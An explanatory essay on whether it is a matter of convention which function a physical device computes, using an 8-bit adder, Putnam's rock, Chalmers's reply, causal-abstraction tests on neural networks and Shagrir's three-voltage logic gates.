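# Whether it is a matter of convention what a physical computer computes and whether it is Turing complete

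## What does it mean to say that a machine computes a function or is Turing complete?

In the theory of computation, mathematicians define abstract devices and prove which problems those devices can and cannot solve. Physical computation is a more philosophical subject, concerned with what it takes for a material object to carry out an abstract computation. In the book review *Neal G. Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini’s The Physical Signature of Computation*, Kersten (2026) describes the problem as saying what distinguishes phones, laptops and brains from things like rocks, planetary systems and buckets of water. Most people feel sure there is a difference but find it hard to say what it is.

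One difficulty is that addition covers infinitely many pairs of numbers, and Turing completeness, defined below, concerns tasks of unlimited length, while calculators and laptops are finite objects that wear out and make errors. For example, an 8-bit adder is a circuit with two groups of eight input wires and one group of eight output wires. Given 200 and 100, it outputs 44. Most engineers would still say that it adds, and that it outputs 44 because the sum is too big for eight bits. This is sensible, but it depends on several decisions that a person with a voltmeter and no manual might be unable to make.

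### Functions and Turing machines

In mathematics, a function pairs each input from some set with exactly one output. Addition pairs (2, 3) with 5, (200, 100) with 300, and so on for every pair of whole numbers. The function doesn't include a method for finding the output, and very different methods can produce the same pairing.

In 1936 Alan Turing described the abstract device now called a Turing machine in order to study methods. The machine has a tape of squares that never runs out, a head that sits over one square at a time, and finitely many internal states. For each combination of internal state and symbol under the head, a finite table lists what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Copeland and Shagrir explain in *The Church-Turing Thesis* that a "computer" in those days was a clerk who worked out numbers by rote, and that the machine is an idealised version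 of such a clerk, one who can work without end. The clerk's next step depends only on the symbols in view and the clerk's present state of mind. The clerk can see only a limited number of squares at once, and a simple step alters at most one symbol.

The following Turing machine adds two numbers, written on its tape as rows of strokes with one blank square between them. The machine starts at the leftmost stroke, moves right to the blank, and writes a stroke there. It then continues right to the next blank, steps back one square, erases the stroke it finds, and stops. Given rows of three and two strokes, it leaves a row of five. Its table of instructions has five entries, which suffice for numbers of any size.

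A function is *computable* if some Turing machine outputs its value for every input after finitely many steps. Other logicians in the 1930s proposed definitions that looked quite different from Turing's, but they all turned out to cover the same functions. The Church-Turing thesis, in its original form, is that these are all the functions an idealised clerk could compute. Whether something similar is true of every physical system is a separate question.

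Turing also showed that a single machine, the *universal* machine, can simulate any other Turing machine. Its tape holds the other machine's table, written as a string of symbols, followed by that machine's input. The universal machine looks up the table's entries and carries them out one at a time. This requires an encoding, a rule that pairs symbols or physical states with the numbers or programs they stand for. A system is *Turing complete*, or universal, if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, given a suitable program.

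A *finite-state machine* has a fixed, finite number of states and no tape to write on. It cannot check whether two rows of strokes are equally long if the rows can be any length, because it would need a separate state for each possible count. A laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory has about 64 billion bits, so its memory has a fixed number of possible states, about 2 to the power of 64 billion. People disagree about whether such a computer is Turing complete. Noosphere89's LessWrong post *Can a finite physical device be Turing equivalent?* (2025) argued that a real computer is, because the same program would handle larger inputs if someone added memory and time. A commenter replied that a device with *n* bits of state must halt or start repeating itself within 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, which makes it a finite-state machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*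 describes modern computers as universal for as long as they have time and memory, but notes that, strictly, a universal machine needs unbounded memory, which no computer has.

### Why every finite function is computable

There are 256 × 256 = 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers, and a Turing machine's table can contain a list of all of them with an output for each. The machine reads the sixteen input bits one by one and enters a different state for each string it could have read so far. After the sixteenth bit, its state is unique to that pair, so it writes the listed output and stops.

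The construction works for any list. Someone could fill in the outputs by rolling a 256-sided die, and the resulting function would be as computable as addition. All 256<sup>65,536</sup> functions of this shape are computable. A function with finitely many inputs is computable even if nobody knows which list is correct. For example, one function takes a program of up to a thousand characters and gives 1 if the program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. There are finitely many such programs, so a correct list exists and so does a Turing machine that contains it, although mathematicians have no general method for filling in such lists.

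The trick fails for infinitely many inputs, because the list would have infinitely many rows and a Turing machine's table must be finite. Most functions on the whole numbers are not computable, because the Turing machines can be put in a single numbered sequence and there are too many functions for that. For example, if the machines are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, no machine computes the function *d*, where *d*(*n*) is one more than the output of machine *n* on input *n*, or 0 if that machine never delivers an output. If some machine *k* computed *d*, its output on input *k* would have to be one more than itself.

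The 8-bit adder therefore computes a computable function, but so does any circuit with finitely many inputs, including a broken one with stable faults. Calling a function "computable" rules something out only when someone describes the circuit as computing a function on an infinite domain, such as addition on all the whole numbers, and a finite circuit can only handle a finite part of that domain.

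### Four decisions about an 8-bit adder

*Implementation* is the relation between a physical system and the abstract computation it is said to perform. The simplest account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Hilary Putnam in the 1960s, uses a mapping that assigns abstract states to physical ones. The system implements the computation if its physical changes mirror the computation's steps under this mapping. Philosophers have since proposed many restrictions on which mappings are acceptable.

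Someone must decide which voltages count as 0 and which as 1. A designer might count anything under 0.8 volts as 0 and anything over 2 volts as 1, and ignore the band between. Under this rule, suppose the circuit receives 11001000 and 01100100, the usual binary numerals for 200 and 100, and outputs 00101100, the numeral for 44. If the rule is reversed on every wire, so that low voltages count as 1, the same inputs become the numerals for 55 and 155, and the same output becomes the numeral for 211, which is 55 + 155 + 1. Under the reversed rule the circuit always computes the sum plus one, apart from the cut-off at eight bits. The essay *Pondering computation in the real world* gives a smaller example, a circuit that adds single bits and displays its result on a red and a green light. Swapping the labels on the lights doesn't physically change the circuit.

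Even after we settle which voltages count as 0 and 1, we still have to choose which number each bit string stands for. Programmers who need negative numbers usually use the *two's complement* scheme, in which an 8-bit string that begins with 1 stands for its ordinary value minus 256. Under this scheme 11001000 stands for −56, and 44 is the correct answer because −56 + 100 = 44. But when the circuit adds 100 and 100, it outputs 11001000, which is correct on the ordinary reading (200) and incorrect under two's complement (−56).

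It is harder to say what the device would do beyond 8 bits. On the plain reading, its output matches ordinary addition for the 32,896 of the 65,536 pairs whose sum is at most 255. For the other 32,640, the output is the sum minus 256. One person may say that the circuit adds but has run out of room, while another may say that it computes addition modulo 256, the arithmetic of a clock with 256 hours, and so has all the room it needs. Each can point to a larger machine that fits their description. Connecting the lost ninth bit to a second adder lets the two together output 300, while a different larger machine discards that bit. Measurements on the original eight output wires are the same in both cases, so they can't settle which larger machine is the same device with more room. Saul Kripke's sceptic about rule-following raises the same doubt about people who add.

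Finally, someone must say which outputs count as errors. Suppose a cosmic ray flips one output bit, so the circuit outputs 108 instead of 44. A commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Abstracted idealized dynamics* considers a calculator in this situation and points out that all its parts still work perfectly according to physics, so physics cannot be the standard people use when they say it is malfunctioning. The standard is a *specification*, a statement of what the device is supposed to do. If the specification is addition modulo 256, then 44 is right and 108 is wrong, but if it is ordinary addition, both are wrong.

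### Lewis on convention

Calling all four decisions "just conventions" requires some care, because many people take a convention to be something that somebody once agreed on. The philosopher W. V. Quine thought this was a problem for the idea that language rests on convention, since people would have needed a language to reach the first agreement. David Lewis replied in *Convention* (1969) that agreement is only one of several ways a convention can begin.

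He starts with the *coordination problem*, a situation in which each person wants to do whatever fits with what the others do, and more than one arrangement would fit. In Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both parties rang back, or neither did, they stayed cut off. Residents got into the habit of having the original caller ring back while the other waited, and newcomers heard about this or picked it up. The opposite habit would have worked nearly as well, but each resident kept to the existing one because the others did.

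Lewis's fuller definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, concerns a regularity in how the members of a population act in a recurring situation. The regularity is a convention if:

- everyone conforms to it, and expects everyone else to;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers general conformity, on condition that at least all but one conform;
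- some rival regularity, incompatible with the first, would have commanded the same conditional preference;
- all of this is common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Lewis later allowed for occasional exceptions. The rule about voltages fits his account of convention well. Engineers build chips that must connect to other people's chips, so a single chip with its voltages reversed would be useless, but if all chips were reversed, they would work much as they do now. The rule would still be a convention if a published standard imposed penalties for breaking it. Lewis similarly argues that fines from traffic police do not make driving on the right any less conventional, because drivers would change sides anyway if everyone else did.

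Two's complement is a less pure case, because it spread partly for a practical reason. It lets one adder circuit handle both signed and unsigned numbers. That does not disqualify it, since Lewis requires only that each alternative be good enough that people would follow it if others did. Some later writers, including Cailin O'Connor, treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree, which seems natural here. Tyler Burge objected to another part of Lewis's account, arguing that people can follow a convention without knowing of any alternative. Members of an isolated society, for example, might believe that theirs is the only possible language. A programmer who has never heard of another way to write negative numbers is in much the same position.

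### Conventional, interest-relative and observer-dependent descriptions

In Lewis's sense, a description is *conventional* when its truth depends on a regularity that people follow because others follow it. It is *interest-relative* when it depends on what a describer wants to explain or use, whether or not anyone else agrees. A technician looking for a bad connection describes the adder in volts, while a shopkeeper describes it as a machine for totals and calls 44 a fault. A castaway who wired up the circuit alone and read its lights by a private code would have a purpose but no convention, since nobody else would follow the code. Philosophers sometimes also use "convention" for a stipulation that one person could make alone, as Henri Poincaré did about geometry.

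*Observer-dependence* is a stronger claim than conventionality or interest-relativity. It means that a description of a system would not be true without someone to interpret the system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Searle held that whether a physical system implements a computation depends on how an observer interprets it. A description can be interest-relative without being observer-dependent if interests only select which facts to report. A farmer may report rainfall and a pilot wind because those matter for their jobs, but the rain would have fallen with nobody there to measure it. Facts that depend on convention are also real. A banknote has value largely because of convention, but a visitor with no part in the convention can still be wrong about whether it has value.

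Conventionalism about computation is trivially true in one sense, because the word "adds", like any word, could have meant something else. Lewis remarks that this leaves necessary truths and geological truths untouched, since convention governs only the words in which people state them. The interesting thesis holds fixed the language and every physical fact about the device itself. Conventionalists claim that these together do not determine which function the device computes and that a convention among makers and users settles it, so if they had followed a different regularity, the same circuit would have computed a different function. For Turing completeness, the thesis is that a convention settles which encodings are acceptable and which limits of memory and time a describer may ignore.

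Realists deny this because they hold that the physical facts settle which function a circuit computes, perhaps because its causal organisation singles out one function. Others grant that the physical facts leave the question open but doubt that a social convention settles it. Coelho Mollo's *Against computational perspectivalism* rejects computational perspectivalism, the view that computation depends on the explanatory perspectives that observers take towards physical systems, and attributes versions of it to Paul Schweizer and Joe Dewhurst. An explanatory perspective can belong to one person, so the view is closer to interest-relativity than to convention in Lewis's sense.

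The thesis could be true in some cases and false in others. It is most plausible for voltages and numerals, where engineers have to match one another. It is much less clear how a regularity in what people do could determine what the adder would output for numbers that nobody can feed into it.

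## Can any physical object be described as computing anything?

The simple mapping account of implementation places no limits on the mapping. Putnam himself later used this freedom to argue that every ordinary object implements every finite-state machine. If he was right, there is little point in asking whether the 8-bit adder computes ordinary addition or addition modulo 256, because the table it sits on would also compute both.

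### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Putnam gave his proof in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). It concerns machines that take no input and move from state to state by a fixed rule. His example machine alternates between two states, so over seven minutes it goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A.

Putnam assumes that a rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice between, say, 12:00 and 12:07. This is plausible for any object that isn't sealed off from its surroundings, because light, heat and gravity from outside keep altering it slightly. The influence of a nearby object that behaves like a clock is enough to make the rock's state at each moment different from every earlier one.

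We can divide the period into minutes. Let *s*<sub>1</sub> be the collection of all the exact states the rock passes through in the first minute, *s*<sub>2</sub> the collection for the second minute, and so on up to *s*<sub>7</sub>. Since no state recurs, no state belongs to two collections. We define A as "*s*<sub>1</sub> or *s*<sub>3</sub> or *s*<sub>5</sub> or *s*<sub>7</sub>" and B as "*s*<sub>2</sub> or *s*<sub>4</sub> or *s*<sub>6</sub>". The rock is in A for the first minute and in B for the second, and it keeps alternating until 12:07. Its changes match the machine's steps, so on the simplest account it implements the machine.

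The construction depends on defining A as a disjunction, a list of alternatives joined by "or". The four collections in A need have nothing in common except that Putnam put them on the same list. The same method works for any run of any machine without inputs, since a longer run only requires dividing the time into shorter intervals.

Putnam's result is weaker for machines with inputs and outputs, because the object must already give the right output for each input. If it does, a similar relabelling allows it to be described as going through the internal states of any machine with the same input-output behaviour. A device that gives correct sums would then count equally as carrying digits from column to column and as looking up each sum in a list.

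In 1990 John Searle similarly claimed that the molecules in his wall could be interpreted as running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in their movements has the program's structure. Schweizer (2019), in *Computation in Physical Systems: a Normative Mapping Account*, points out that Searle offered no further defence. Jack Copeland later supplied a proof, although he went on to reject the simple account of implementation. Copeland also noticed that the argument was old. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman had objected to Bertrand Russell that if we know only that the world has a certain structure, we know little more than how many things are in it, because we can define relations that give any large enough collection that structure.

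Putnam and Searle were both arguing against the computational theory of mind, according to which to have a mind is to implement the right computation. If a rock implements every computation, it implements that one too, and the theory implies that it has a mind. Defenders of the theory therefore looked for a stricter account of implementation.

### Untried inputs and separate parts

David Chalmers gave one of the best-known replies in *Does a rock implement every finite-state automaton?* (1996). He objected that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock happened to do. If someone had hit the rock with a hammer at 12:03, it would have entered a state outside the seven collections, which the mapping does not label. A real two-state machine, by contrast, would go to A whenever it was in B, even in situations that never arise. Chalmers therefore required the mapping to hold also for states the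 system does not enter and inputs it does not receive.

This excludes Putnam's rock, but Chalmers showed that it doesn't exclude much else. He imagined an object with two working parts, a clock that keeps counting upwards whatever else happens and a dial that stays where someone sets it. Suppose we want this object to implement a machine with three states, in which A leads to B, B leads to A, and C leads to A. A run that starts in A never reaches C, so Putnam's method would leave C without any physical counterpart. The dial fixes this:

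| | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | A | B | A |

Each cell of the table is a physical state, consisting of a dial setting and a clock reading. Whichever cell the object is in, the next tick takes it to a cell with the right label. If somebody knocks the dial from 1 to 2, the object moves to another labelled cell and continues correctly from there. So the mapping holds even for cases that never arise, although the object is only a stopwatch with a dial. With enough dial settings and ticks, it would implement any finite-state machine that takes no inputs. For a machine that takes inputs, the object also needs a part that records every input so far, and we label each possible record with the state the machine would have reached.

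Chalmers concluded that the problem was treating a machine's state as a single unstructured item, like the letter A. A real computer's state has components, such as the values of its memory cells, and each cell's next value depends on particular other cells. He proposed that each component of the abstract state must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and that these parts must affect one another as the components do.

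The clock and dial cannot meet this demand in any obvious way. In the adder, raising the voltage on the wire that carries a 1 from the third column to the fourth changes the fourth output bit. Nothing in the stopwatch corresponds to that wire. A wall has many separate regions, but someone would have to find one for every wire in the adder, such that altering one region altered the right others and left the rest alone, for all 65,536 pairs of inputs. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if an ordinary wall met this demand, which grows quickly with the size of the machine, since a machine with 100 two-valued components has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible states.

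### Schweizer's defence of liberal mappings

Paul Schweizer thinks philosophers should keep the simple account and give up the idea that implementing a computation is enough for having a mind. Without that idea, he sees nothing alarming in a rock that implements every computation. He compares this to the way any group of oxygen molecules belongs to endlessly many sets and can be numbered in endlessly many ways, which nobody considers a problem. We only care about a few sets, such as the residents of a country when a census is due.

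Schweizer has separate arguments against Chalmers's requirements. He challenges the demand for the right causal links by describing how he works through a small Turing machine with pencil and paper, drawing the tape afresh at each step. No drawing causes the next one. He makes each drawing because he understands the instructions and chooses to follow them, and nobody knows whether the causes in his brain resemble the structure of the machine. The earlier paper, *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, describes a man who follows a rule book but tosses a coin before every step and would abandon the rules if it came up tails. The coin comes up heads every time, and Schweizer says the man has still carried out the computation.

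In these examples, it seems more natural to say that the person and the paper together do the computing and that the drawings record it. A film of a calculator also contains the right sequence of images, but few people would say that the film adds numbers. Schweizer can fairly reply that this begs the question against him, but his examples will mainly persuade people who already think that a correct sequence is enough for computation.

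Schweizer's argument about untried inputs is stronger. Chalmers's requirement cannot mean that a device must handle every input the abstract machine can handle, because no device does. A Turing machine with four instructions can add one stroke to a row of any length, and most of those rows would not fit in the galaxy. Schweizer asks about a pocket calculator that accepts numbers of up to six digits. If it counts as an adder even though it cannot add a million and a million, then handling some limited number of untried inputs must be enough, and he sees no principled way to set that number. In some cases we might want only a single answer. He also cites J. M. Bishop's extension of Putnam's method, which handles any finite set of untried cases fixed in advance. The calculator also handles only a finite set.

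Schweizer is right that there is no sharp cut-off, but it doesn't follow that the calculator and the rock are equivalent. The calculator gives the right sum for a trillion pairs of six-digit numbers, and its user needs to know only ten numerals and a few buttons. The mapping for Bishop's rock would need a new entry for every case, and whoever wrote the entry would need to know the answer first. Schweizer more or less grants this. He calls mappings like Putnam's *ex post facto*, meaning that their makers start from a run they already know and fit labels to it, and he says that this is why people pay for calculators and not for rocks. But he insists that the difference is one of usefulness.

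Schweizer concludes from this that computation is a "conventional" kind. He contrasts water, a natural kind with its own microstructure, with tables. Whether something meets the criteria for being a table may be perfectly objective, but the criteria come from human practices. He adds that if a device has two acceptable interpretations, there is no fact about which computation it "really" performs, and reinterpreting 0 and 1 always supplies a second interpretation.

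Hardly any of this is convention in Lewis's sense, though, because when one philosopher writes out a table of labels for a wall, no one else has to use the same labels. Schweizer's tests of usefulness, which include whether we can measure the device's states and set its starting point, depend on our interests and on the technology of the day. He also calls computation observer-dependent, which is hard to reconcile with the simple account. If a mapping only has to exist for a system to implement a computation, then the rock implemented every finite-state machine long before there were any observers, and this fact, though useless, would not depend on anyone's interpretation.

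### Can the wall play chess?

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson draws on the theory of how much work computations take. He argues that when someone uses a deviant mapping to get answers out of an object, the mapping does all the computing.

Suppose a man says that his wall plays chess. A visitor sets up a position on a board and asks for the wall's move. The man must translate the position into a state of the wall, let the molecules jiggle for a while, and translate their new arrangement back into a move. The jiggling has nothing to do with chess, so he gets a good move only if his translation rule pairs the new arrangement with one. To write that rule, he must work out a good move himself or get one from a chess program. He would therefore play just as well without the wall, or with a bucket of water and a new set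 of labels.

With a laptop, by contrast, translating the chess position means typing in where the pieces stand, and translating back means reading a square off the screen. Both take about as much effort in a hard position as in an easy one, and neither requires any skill at chess. Without the laptop, the good moves stop. We can therefore ask of any object whether it saves work compared with doing the translation without it.

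The physicist David Wolpert and Jan Korbel turn this into a formal condition in *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025). They say that researchers very often assume, but almost never state, that the encoding and decoding must not do any serious computation. In the extreme case, the encoding already contains the final answer and the physical system doesn't have to change at all. To prevent this, Wolpert and Korbel suggest limiting the time or memory that the encoding and decoding may use. A common choice is polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.

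The limit is hard to choose. Addition takes only polynomial time, so a translator allowed polynomial time could do all the adding without using the wall. But Wolpert and Korbel note that when the computation itself takes more than polynomial time, we might want to allow harder translations too. Such limits also apply only to problems whose inputs can be arbitrarily large. Ordinary chess has finitely many positions and 8-bit addition has finitely many inputs, and looking up an answer in a fixed list counts as polynomial time however long the list is. For a particular wall and game, we therefore have to count the translator's actual steps and decide how many are too many.

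Still, the wall would fail under any sensible limit. There are more than 10<sup>40</sup> legal chess positions, and the man needs the answer to each one before he can read it off the wall. But the test can't be used to choose between two translations that both take little work. Reversing the voltage rule on the adder takes almost no work, and the reversed circuit saves as much work as the original for a user who wants the sum plus one.

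### One system, infinitely many computations

Wolpert and Korbel also prove a result that resembles Putnam's but is much more limited. It concerns systems that are already universal under some decoding, meaning that the starting state encodes a program and its input, and a later state encodes the output if the program halts.

Some of the system's possible starting states encode a program that doubles numbers, together with an input. If we keep only those states and relabel each one with its input alone, the state that stood for "the doubling program with input 7" now stands for 7, and the system computes doubling under the new decoding. The same relabelling works for every other program. Since there are infinitely many programs, the system performs infinitely many computations under different decodings without any change in its physics.

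None of these decodings does any of the computing itself, and each holds for every input on which its program halts. But the result doesn't show that one run of the system is infinitely many computations at once, because the new labels for doubling and for squaring apply to different starting states. Saying that the system computes doubling is rather like saying that a laptop is a calculator if we look only at the times when the calculator program is open. The proof also needs infinitely many distinct states, so it applies to idealised systems and not to walls.

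The result matters more when no designer has specified how to decode the system. Wolpert and Korbel distinguish constructed computers, whose designers fix the decoding before building them, from systems such as brains, cells and ant colonies, where a scientist has to infer a decoding or impose one. For these systems, they say, asking which single computation the system performs is ill-posed as it stands. They prefer to ask which computations the system emulates, and then to add constraints such as the limits on translation. Once the definition of emulation and the constraints are fixed, the answer is a matter of mathematics and physics.

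### Neural networks that match any algorithm

Researchers who study artificial neural networks now face a version of Putnam's problem. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them. Its designers know every number in it, but they usually don't know what procedure it has learned. One way to find out is *causal abstraction*, in which a researcher proposes an algorithm and tests whether the network's inner parts behave like the algorithm's variables.

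Suppose a network receives two pairs of items and must output "true" if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and "false" otherwise. A natural algorithm checks whether the items in the left pair are equal, does the same for the right pair, and compares the two results. To test whether some part of the network stores the result for the left pair, we can run the network on two inputs, copy that part's values from one run into the other, and check whether the output matches what the algorithm predicts. The share of swaps for which it does is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

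This test meets both of Chalmers's demands, because it concerns separate parts and covers states that the network would not have entered by itself. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) makes the connection explicit and offers the method as an account of implementation. However, networks usually spread a piece of information over many units, so there may be no single unit to copy. Researchers therefore apply a reversible function, the *alignment map*, to a whole layer, swap part of the result, and reverse the function. Most use only rotations or other linear functions, which form new variables by adding up multiples of the old ones.

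Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function at all. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly with any network, provided that:

- the possible inputs can be listed in a sequence, as sentences can;
- different inputs always produce different activity in every layer;
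- in every layer, some pattern of activity would lead to each possible output;
- the network is large enough, and its layers suitably ordered, to fit the algorithm's steps;
- the network already solves the task.

Roughly, the activity in a layer identifies the input, so a complicated enough map can compute from that activity whatever the algorithm would have computed, and then give the network an activity pattern that produces the required output. The last assumption in the list resembles the version of Putnam's theorem for machines with inputs and outputs. The assumption fixes which function the network computes for the task, but not how the network computes it.

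The experiments went further than the theorem. In a small three-layer network trained on the matching-pairs task, swaps made with linear maps worked well in the early layers and much less well in the third, which seemed to show where the network kept its intermediate results. With flexible maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so the pattern vanished. Sutter and colleagues then tried untrained networks with random connections, and still got over 80% of swaps right with their most complex map.

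They also tested whether language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers) could name the recipient in sentences where one of two people gives something to the other. Only the larger models learned to do this, yet the maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover the untrained models, since they don't solve the task.

Aaronson's question about whether the mapping is doing the computing applies here, because the flexible map for the three-layer network was itself a ten-layer neural network. Sutter and colleagues found that the map's accuracy dropped sharply when none of the people's names in the test sentences had appeared in its training data, which suggests that it had learned about particular names. For one proposed algorithm for the matching-pairs task, which stores a copy of the first item, accuracy stayed near 50%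 with every kind of map they tried. They attributed this to the map's limited capacity. A mapping can therefore be hard to find in practice even when one provably exists.

A simple remedy would be to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues found that the accuracy of linear maps on the largest model rose roughly as the model learned the task, as one would hope, but they said they could not turn this into a formal argument for linearity. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) later cast doubt on the remedy by showing that one can use even a linear map to attribute to a network a step that it doesn't perform.

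The paper begins with an invented rule of grammar, in which a male subject takes a singular verb and a female subject a plural one. No competent model of English follows this rule. But such a model may have one direction of activity that differs between male and female subjects, and another, unrelated direction that makes the next verb more likely to be plural. A linear map can join the two, so that swapping in a female subject also pushes the verb towards the plural. The swap test then gives the answers that the invented rule predicts. The paper proves that such a map exists whenever both directions exist and the two groups of inputs are far enough apart compared with the spread within each group. A similar proof, with stricter assumptions, covers rotations.

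The same thing happened with addition. Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, adds two-digit numbers correctly 99.1% of the time. Researchers had suggested that it might carry the one as schoolchildren do. Rotations had failed to find a "carry" variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map seemed to succeed. With this map, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11, which is zero, lowers the answer from 91 to 81. Sutter and colleagues then deleted the two dimensions of activity that the map had picked out. The model still got 98.8% of its sums right, only slightly fewer than when they deleted two random dimensions. This suggests that the model hardly uses this "carry" when it adds, though they caution that the deletion is strong evidence but not proof, because models can sometimes make up for a missing part.

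### Are the restrictions discovered or chosen?

Schweizer might welcome Geiger and colleagues' response to the 2025 theorem. They keep a liberal definition of implementation, on which the deviant maps count, because even a deviant map gives whoever has it real control over the network. But they say that which maps are worth using depends on what we want to explain. Usually we want to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training. Suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces are alike in the matching-pairs sense. If she does this by judging whether the items in each pair are the same and then comparing the two judgements, she should also manage with arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. A mapping that works only for the shapes and faces already tested gives us no reason to expect that.

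So people adopt the restriction because they want to make predictions, but that interest doesn't determine which mappings satisfy it. Sutter and colleagues had to run the test to learn that their map failed on new names, and they could not have made it succeed by agreeing that it should. Similarly, people choose how many untried inputs to require and how much work a translation may involve, but whether a given mapping meets those requirements is a matter of fact.

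Separate parts are a harder case. In the adder they are wires, which are easy to trace, and it would be unreasonable to divide the circuit any other way. The units of a neural network are just as easy to find, but dividing the network into units often fails to reveal any algorithm, so researchers have to choose a family of alignment maps before they can look for parts. The carry experiment suggests that this choice can be wrong, or at least that a map from an approved family can mislead. The deletion test checked whether the network needs the part to do its ordinary work, which does not depend on which maps anyone prefers.

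The exact threshold also matters less than it may seem. There is no exact number of untried inputs at which an object becomes an adder, just as there is no exact number of grains that makes a heap, but one grain is still not a heap. Almost any threshold that the calculator meets will exclude Putnam's rock, if we also require that the labels not contain the answers. This exclusion does not depend on a convention in Lewis's sense, like the engineers' rule about voltages. If everyone agreed to treat rocks as adding machines, people would still have to do the sums themselves, as would a castaway with no one to agree with.

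However, these restrictions give no reason to prefer the designer's reading of the adder to the one with the voltages reversed. The reversed reading also holds for all 65,536 pairs of inputs, assigns each bit to its own wire and takes almost no work to apply.

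## Do the physical facts single out one function that a device computes?

The reversed reading of the 8-bit adder passes the tests that rule out Putnam's rock, and the same problem arises for the logic gates that engineers use to build adders.

A logic gate takes one or more bits and outputs a bit. The gate below has two input wires and one output wire, and its output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high.

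| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | high |
| high | low | low |
| low | high | low |
| low | low | low |

If high means 1 and low means 0, the gate computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high means 0 and low means 1, the gate computes OR, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 0. Fresco and Miłkowski (2019) remark in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet* that a conventional AND gate can just as well be used to compute disjunction (OR).

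We can also use one rule for the inputs and another for the output, which adds NAND (AND with its outputs reversed) and NOR (OR with its outputs reversed):

| | High output means 1 | High output means 0 |
|---|---|---|
| High inputs mean 1 | AND | NAND |
| High inputs mean 0 | NOR | OR |

Reading inputs and outputs by different rules is awkward when one gate feeds another, because the same voltage on the same wire would mean 1 as the first gate's output and 0 as the second gate's input. But some real devices have no single rule for both. *When does a physical system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2014) mentions computing based on nuclear magnetic resonance, in which the input bits are phases and delays of radio pulses and the output bit is the strength of a signal in a spectrum.

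Relabelling can make the gate compute only some of the 16 functions from two bits to one bit. In AND, OR, NAND and NOR, three of the four rows have the same output. New labels can change which row differs and whether its output is 0 or 1, but they can't change the three-to-one split. XOR gives 1 when exactly one input is 1, so its outputs split two and two, and no relabelling makes this gate compute it. Even if each wire has its own rule, the gate can compute only the eight functions with a three-to-one split, so the physical facts exclude the other eight.

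### A gate with three voltage ranges

AND and OR could be seen as two names for one pattern in this gate, with the choice between them like the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, describes a gate that is harder to explain this way. It distinguishes low (0–3 volts), medium (4–6 volts) and high (7–10 volts). It outputs high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise.

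Even if high always means 1 and low always means 0, medium could mean either. If medium means 0, the gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are high, so it computes AND. If medium means 1, the gate outputs 0 only when both inputs are low, so it computes OR. The two readings differ in where they divide the voltages, without swapping the labels for high and low.

Shagrir's second gate outputs high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. It computes XOR if medium counts as 0, and OR if medium counts as 1. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 cannot turn one of these functions into the other, because XOR gives the same output for two of the four input pairs and the opposite output for the other two, while OR divides them three to one.

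He then connects both gates to the same two input wires. If medium counts as 0, the pair adds two one-digit binary numbers. The AND gate gives the left digit of the sum and the XOR gate gives the right one. Two high inputs produce high and medium, which reads as 10, the binary numeral for two. If medium counts as 1, both gates compute OR, and the same voltages read as 11. So whether this circuit adds depends on whether we count medium as 0 or 1.

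Both readings also pass the tests that exclude the rock. Shagrir thinks such circuits are probably feasible, though perhaps expensive. The ambiguity also tends to persist in larger circuits. He cites a proof by Fresco, Copeland and Wolf that, with five or more gates like these, the two readings are very unlikely to yield logically equivalent functions.

The physical facts still permit only two of the three ways to sort three ranges into two groups. They exclude the one that puts high and low together and leaves medium by itself. Under this grouping, the first gate doesn't compute any function on bits, because the groups of its inputs don't always determine the group of its output. Two inputs from the high-and-low group give high if both are high, but medium if one is high and the other is low.

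### Choosing by content

Shagrir's solution is that the *content* of a device's states, meaning what they represent, determines which function the device computes. Suppose the first gate is part of a sensor whose medium and high outputs represent oranges and whose low output represents apples. Medium and high then count as the same value, so the gate computes OR. If somebody moves the sensor to a setting where medium represents apples, the gate computes AND, although nothing inside it has changed.

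For Shagrir, replacing apples and oranges with red and green would make no difference, because it matters only which voltages have the same content and which have different contents. He also holds that the gate implements both AND and OR regardless of what anyone thinks, and that content only determines which of the two counts as its computation in a given context.

In an ordinary gate with two voltage ranges, high and low have different contents whether high means 1 or 0, so swapping the labels doesn't change the grouping. Oddly, the swap then seems not to change what the gate computes by Shagrir's own standard. His argument gives content a role in grouping voltages, but a much smaller one in naming the groups.

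On this view, a laptop needs designers or users to give its states their contents. A brain may not, since its contents might come from natural relations between the organism and its surroundings. Neither case requires a convention. One person could build the sensor and decide what "medium" stands for without telling anybody.

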